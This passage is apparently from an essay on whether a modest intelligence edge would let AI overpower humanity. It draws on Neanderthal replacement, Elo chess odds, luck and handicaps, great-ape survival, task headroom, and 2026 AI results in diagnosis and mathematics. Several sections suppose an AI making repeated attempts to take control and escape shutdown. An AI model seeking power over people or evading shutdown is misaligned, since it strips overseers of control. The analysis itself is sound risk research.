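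All three relations give the same 2 percent at 0.14 SD, so we can't use the replacement of the Neanderthals to decide which is right. If we assume a steady increase, one observation gives the slope, but ten SD is about 71 times as far out as 0.14, and any error grows in proportion. The skull measurements are consistent with a gap anywhere from almost zero to 0.4 SD. With a gap of 0.4 SD, the same 2 percent would imply an advantage of 50 percent at ten SD instead of 143 percent.

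The observation counts somewhat against a single threshold. A single threshold placed at random on a range of ten SD would have a 1.4 percent chance of falling inside a gap of 0.14 SD. With 50 such thresholds, the chance that at least one fell inside the gap would be about half, but a curve with 50 small steps is close to a steady increase. So if a tiny gap did decide the outcome, we should suspect that ability matters at many points on the scale. Levelling off is harder to rule out, because a curve can start steeply and flatten soon afterwards.

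Even if the benefits of greater ability level off, the Neanderthals would still have been replaced. If a 2 percent advantage was enough for Homo sapiens to replace them, Homo sapiens would have done so sooner with a 3 percent advantage. As long as more ability never makes a population worse off, a population that wins a contest with a small advantage would also win it with a larger one.

A contest between AI and people would differ from the one between Homo sapiens and Neanderthals. People might start with far more resources than the Neanderthals had, so an advantage that was enough in Ice Age Europe might not be enough now. Modern humans also gained something by being slightly above the Neanderthal level, whereas an AI would have to gain by being above the modern human level. If the useful threshold lay between those two levels, people have already crossed it, and an AI might not gain a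 similar advantage by exceeding them.

### A worked example from chess

Chess players know how their results depend on the gap in skill. On the Elo scale, a player with a lead of D points has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a draw counts as half a win. Leaving draws aside, a 35-point lead wins about 55 percent of games, a 400-point lead 91 percent and an 800-point lead 99 percent.

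A player with a 35-point lead wins about 55 percent of games. That advantage is hard to notice in one game, but it gives the player about an 84 percent chance of winning a majority of 101 games. A small selective advantage compounds over generations for much the same reason. A mental gap of 0.14 SD would give a 54-in-100 edge, which corresponds to a lead of 28 points.

Whether the advantage from greater chess skill levels off depends on how we measure it. Another 35 rating points raise an evenly matched player's expected score by five percentage points, but raise the score of a player already 800 points ahead by less than 0.2 percentage points. The odds of winning, however, grow tenfold with every 400 rating points, from 10 to 1 with a 400-point lead to 100 to 1 with an 800-point lead. A superhuman AI might similarly gain little by becoming cleverer because it was already almost certain to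 win.

Chess players can trust the Elo formula at large rating leads because they have records of games at leads of every size. Even so, Elo's original model had to be corrected because weaker players won more often than it predicted. We have no comparable records of contests between intelligent populations.

Chess also involves almost no luck, and both sides start with the same pieces. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2017) compared the role of skill in different games by measuring how widely players' Elo ratings are spread, since a wider spread means that skill matters more. They found that poker involves about as much skill as chess would if a coin flip decided three out of four games.

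In that version of chess, even a perfect player would win only 62.5 percent of games, half of the coin flips plus all of the real games. An unequal start changes the curve differently. Suppose the stronger player begins without some pieces, a handicap equal to 600 rating points. The table shows the chance of winning a single game, ignoring draws.

| Rating lead | Ordinary chess | Three in four games decided by a coin flip | Handicap worth 600 points |
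|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 35 | 55% | 51% | 4% |
| 400 | 91% | 60% | 24% |
| 800 | 99% | 62% | 76% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 62% | 97% |

Luck flattens the whole curve, so going from a 400-point lead to an 800-point lead adds only two percentage points to the chance of winning. A handicap flattens only the beginning, because a small lead barely helps against it but a large enough lead overcomes it. If people's property, votes and armies act like a handicap on AI, a slightly superhuman AI might fail while a vastly superhuman one still won. If luck dominates, even a vastly superhuman AI might often fail. Luck and family wealth may also partly explain why extra IQ points bring only modest extra earnings.

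Repetition reduces the effect of luck. Lambrecht says in Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* that skill prevails in the long run. According to *ELO System for Skat and Other Games of Chance* (2021), a poker player who is one standard deviation better than an opponent has a 75 percent chance of having won more games after about a hundred. That works out to only about a 53 percent chance of winning each game.

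The danger depends on how many attempts an AI would get to take control. If people could shut it down for good after one failed attempt, a large element of luck would protect them fairly well. If failed attempts went unnoticed or unpunished, people would have to win every time. Against an opponent with a 62 percent chance of winning each attempt, they would survive five attempts less than 1 percent of the time. The Neanderthals were in something like a repeated contest, since bands of the two species met in many valleys over many generations.

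### Why the great apes are still here

The cognitive gap between modern humans and chimpanzees or gorillas is far larger than the gap between modern humans and Neanderthals was, yet the apes have survived and the Neanderthals have not. Someone might conclude that a large gap is safer than a small one.

The apes' survival is not very reassuring in itself. Probably fewer than a million great apes remain, compared with more than eight billion people, and conservationists class every species as endangered or critically endangered. Mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000, largely because people protect their forests and treat their injuries. Their survival has depended on human decisions in which they had no say.

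Neanderthals and apes also differ in how much they competed with modern humans, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the gap's size. Neanderthals and modern humans hunted the same herds and could use the same caves and firewood. Apes live mostly on fruit and leaves in tropical forests, and for most of history few people wanted that land for anything else. Close relatives tend to need the same things, so among living creatures a small gap usually comes with strong competition. Neanderthals could also disappear by interbreeding with modern humans, which apes can't do.

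A made-up example shows how this can mislead. Suppose the harm to the weaker side equals the gap multiplied by the share of its needs that both sides have in common. With a gap of 1 and 90 percent of needs in common, the harm to Neanderthals is 0.9. With a gap of 10 and 5 percent in common, the harm to apes is 0.5. The apes do better, even though a larger gap does more harm when the share of needs in common stays the same.

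To separate the effect of a large gap from the effect of competition, we need cases where the gap is large and both sides want the same thing. Wolves and British farmers wanted the same sheep, and Britain no longer has wild wolves. This is one example, chosen because it fits, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a large gap protects the weaker side.

Ape numbers have fallen over the past few centuries as people brought guns, chainsaws and plantations into the forests, while human brains have hardly changed. This suggests that what people can do matters more to apes than how clever people are. But competition for land grew at the same time as the capability gap, so we can't tell from this history how much of the decline each caused.

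There is also a problem of selection, since the relatives who probably competed with our ancestors most directly are all extinct.

AI needs land, metals and a lot of electricity, which people also want, though it is not a close relative of humans and doesn't need food or caves as Neanderthals did. How strongly AI and people would compete depends on how much computing power AI systems try to get and who decides how much they get. Even if AI's lead over people were as large as people's lead over apes, people might not have somewhere to live undisturbed, the way apes can in forests.

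### How much room there is above human level

A large gap is possible only if people perform far below the best possible level. Grace calls this room for improvement "headroom." Where there is little headroom, the benefits of greater intelligence must level off soon after an AI overtakes people.

Some tasks have almost no room for improvement. No machine can beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, because perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw. Grace suggests that forks may already be 95 percent as good as they can be. An AI might design better forks much faster than people do, but it could never make one twice as good.

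The difficulty of a task can also limit how far an AI could outperform people. Small errors in a weather forecast grow so quickly that Grace doubts an AI could predict the weather much further ahead than people can. Some mathematical problems need so much computation that no method can solve large examples quickly. If human affairs are as unpredictable as the weather, an AI's plans for taking control might fail at about the same stage as anyone else's.

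Grace sees much more room to outperform people at tasks where speed matters and is limited by thinking, or where people use clumsy methods. People can hold only a few digits in their heads, so it was predictable that calculators would beat them at arithmetic. She suspects that much human thought is similarly improvised. For example, she says she uses her intuitions about water to think about macroeconomics.

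Contests also have a lot of headroom in one sense, since the aim is only to do better than an opponent who is also trying to improve. But if both sides get the same help, neither gains an advantage. In Grace's example, the prosecutors and defence lawyers are both incredible AIs, and trial results stay much the same. She guesses that the areas that matter have a lot of headroom, but doesn't think this is obvious.

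A commenter on Grace's essay replied that AI doesn't need much room above human ability to be disruptive. An AI only slightly better than people at business could outcompete most of them almost immediately, and a slightly better military tactic could defeat a country. This is the argument from a slight edge again, and the chess table shows where it is weak. A small lead helps a lot when two sides start level and play many times, but very little against a rival with a big head start.

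What people can do is also not fixed. Grace points out that an AI competes with people who have the best available tools. An AI artist from 2022 would have been far faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of 2022 who used AI image software. She expects a built-in ability to matter most in small, quick tasks. Someone who can multiply large numbers mentally may save money on groceries, but anyone can use a calculator for a big financial decision.

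Another commenter answered that if AI is better than people, two AIs working together should be better than a person working with one. That is plausible once the person no longer contributes anything, but until then the person may catch mistakes that both AIs would make. So the gap in a contest may be smaller than a comparison of AI with unaided people suggests, at least while people have tools as good as the systems they are competing against.

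### AI measured against people

For some difficult tasks, researchers now have evidence about whether performance above human level is possible. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing illness, and *Science* published a study of it on 22 October 2026. The system and a group of doctors worked through simulated cases, asking for more information and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

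EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83 percent of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors were right 36 percent of the time with textbooks and online references and 22 percent without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the doctors 47 percent.

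These figures also show that the room for improvement depends on the task. On the complex cases, the highest possible score was 2.8 times the doctors' score, and MAI-DxO scored 2.3 times as high as they did. On the emergency cases, which the doctors found easier, the maximum was 2.1 times their score, and MAI-DxO reached 1.7. It has already made most of the possible improvement in both sets, so a system a hundred times more intelligent could not improve on its score by as much as it improved on the doctors'.

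The study compared MAI-DxO with individual doctors, not with teams of specialists, who might have done much better on rare diseases. The doctors' scores rose by 14 percentage points when they could look things up, so the study partly measures access to knowledge. The simulations don't show whether patients would recover more often. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system.

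A test at the same hospital had already used real records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that an AI model diagnosed emergency patients at three points between arrival and admission, using only the electronic records and the information available to the doctors at the time. Overall, it outperformed two experienced physicians. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the important result was that it worked with "messy real-world data". Two physicians are a small sample, but the test makes it harder to dismiss the Microsoft result as a product of tidy, artificial cases.

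In mathematics, AI has gone beyond what individual experts or large groups of them could do. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to two problems in linear programming, a way of finding the best plan when resources are limited, such as the most profitable mix of products for a factory with a fixed supply of steel and labour. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls them the two big open problems in optimization.

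The possible plans form a shape with flat sides, often in thousands of dimensions, and the best plan lies at one of its corners. A popular technique, the simplex method, moves along the edges from corner to corner until it finds the best one. In the early days of linear programming, Hirsch asked whether a shape with n sides in d dimensions always has a path of at most n − d edges between any two corners. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape with two corners whose shortest connecting path is about 5 percent longer than that.

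That left open whether the shortest path could ever become dramatically longer. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, its length would never grow faster than some fixed power of n and d. Huiberts says researchers disagreed about whether this was true, and most would not have bet either way. OpenAI's AI disproved the conjecture, and the proof passed the computer proof checker Lean.

The other result is a method that solves linear programs in a number of arithmetic steps that doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. Mathematicians had known since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method that they could solve these problems efficiently, but the number of steps could grow as the numbers got longer.

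People had tried hard to settle the Hirsch question together. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running Polymath3, an open online collaboration on the question, in 2010. He ran another, Polymath10, on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets. OpenAI's release resolved both problems on the same day.

Grace had allowed for this possibility in 2022, in a footnote to her argument that one clever AI can't match a whole society. If several people can solve maths problems of difficulty 9 but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10, adding more people of the same ability may not help. An AI only slightly better than the best mathematician could then outdo all of humanity. Grace's argument still applies to large projects such as the Manhattan Project, but not to problems that depend on a single very hard idea.

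### Being better at a task and having power over people

The Hirsch result is extraordinary mathematics, but it gives its discoverer almost no power. According to Huiberts, the smallest shape in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, and practical versions of the simplex method use tricks that the conjecture ignores. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that one of these tricks, slightly changing the limits in the problem, makes the method reliably fast. Even a more useful discovery would not necessarily have favoured AI over people, because OpenAI published the work and anyone can now use it.

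Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI. A proof needs no land, money or cooperation, and a computer can check it. Someone trying to take control of a country would need all three, would face opposition, and could not check the plan in advance. Even if an AI proved 99 percent of the theorems it attempted, we would not know what chance its advantage in intelligence gave it of winning such a contest.

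These results do show that human ability isn't close to a natural limit in at least some demanding fields, which removes one reason for expecting AI's advantage to stay small. They leave open whether there is as much room for improvement in persuasion, military planning or politics, where Grace's examples of unpredictable events and well-matched opponents are more relevant.

Test scores also don't measure how much work AI systems are doing or what it is for. Grace points out that AI systems with slightly more total ability than John von Neumann probably could not take over the world, while systems with the ability of a million modern civilizations probably could. Only the ability they used for their own goals would count toward a takeover, and a system can diagnose patients better than any doctor without using that ability to seek power.

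MAI-DxO also can't prescribe a drug unless a hospital lets it, and Grace expects people to hesitate to give AI systems such permission. She argues that AI systems have a serious disadvantage as employees because nobody understands them well enough to be sure of their goals or future behavior. Even a trustworthy system is worth less to an employer who can't confirm that it can be trusted.

But that hesitation does more harm the better the system is. Suppose a doctor and MAI-DxO examine the same complex case independently, and their errors are unrelated. When only one of them is right, it will be the system about 90 percent of the time, which is roughly the expected score of a chess player with a 375-point rating lead. If both tend to fail on the same hard cases, the figure is even higher. A doctor who kept the final say and wanted the best for patients would nearly always have to follow the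 system.
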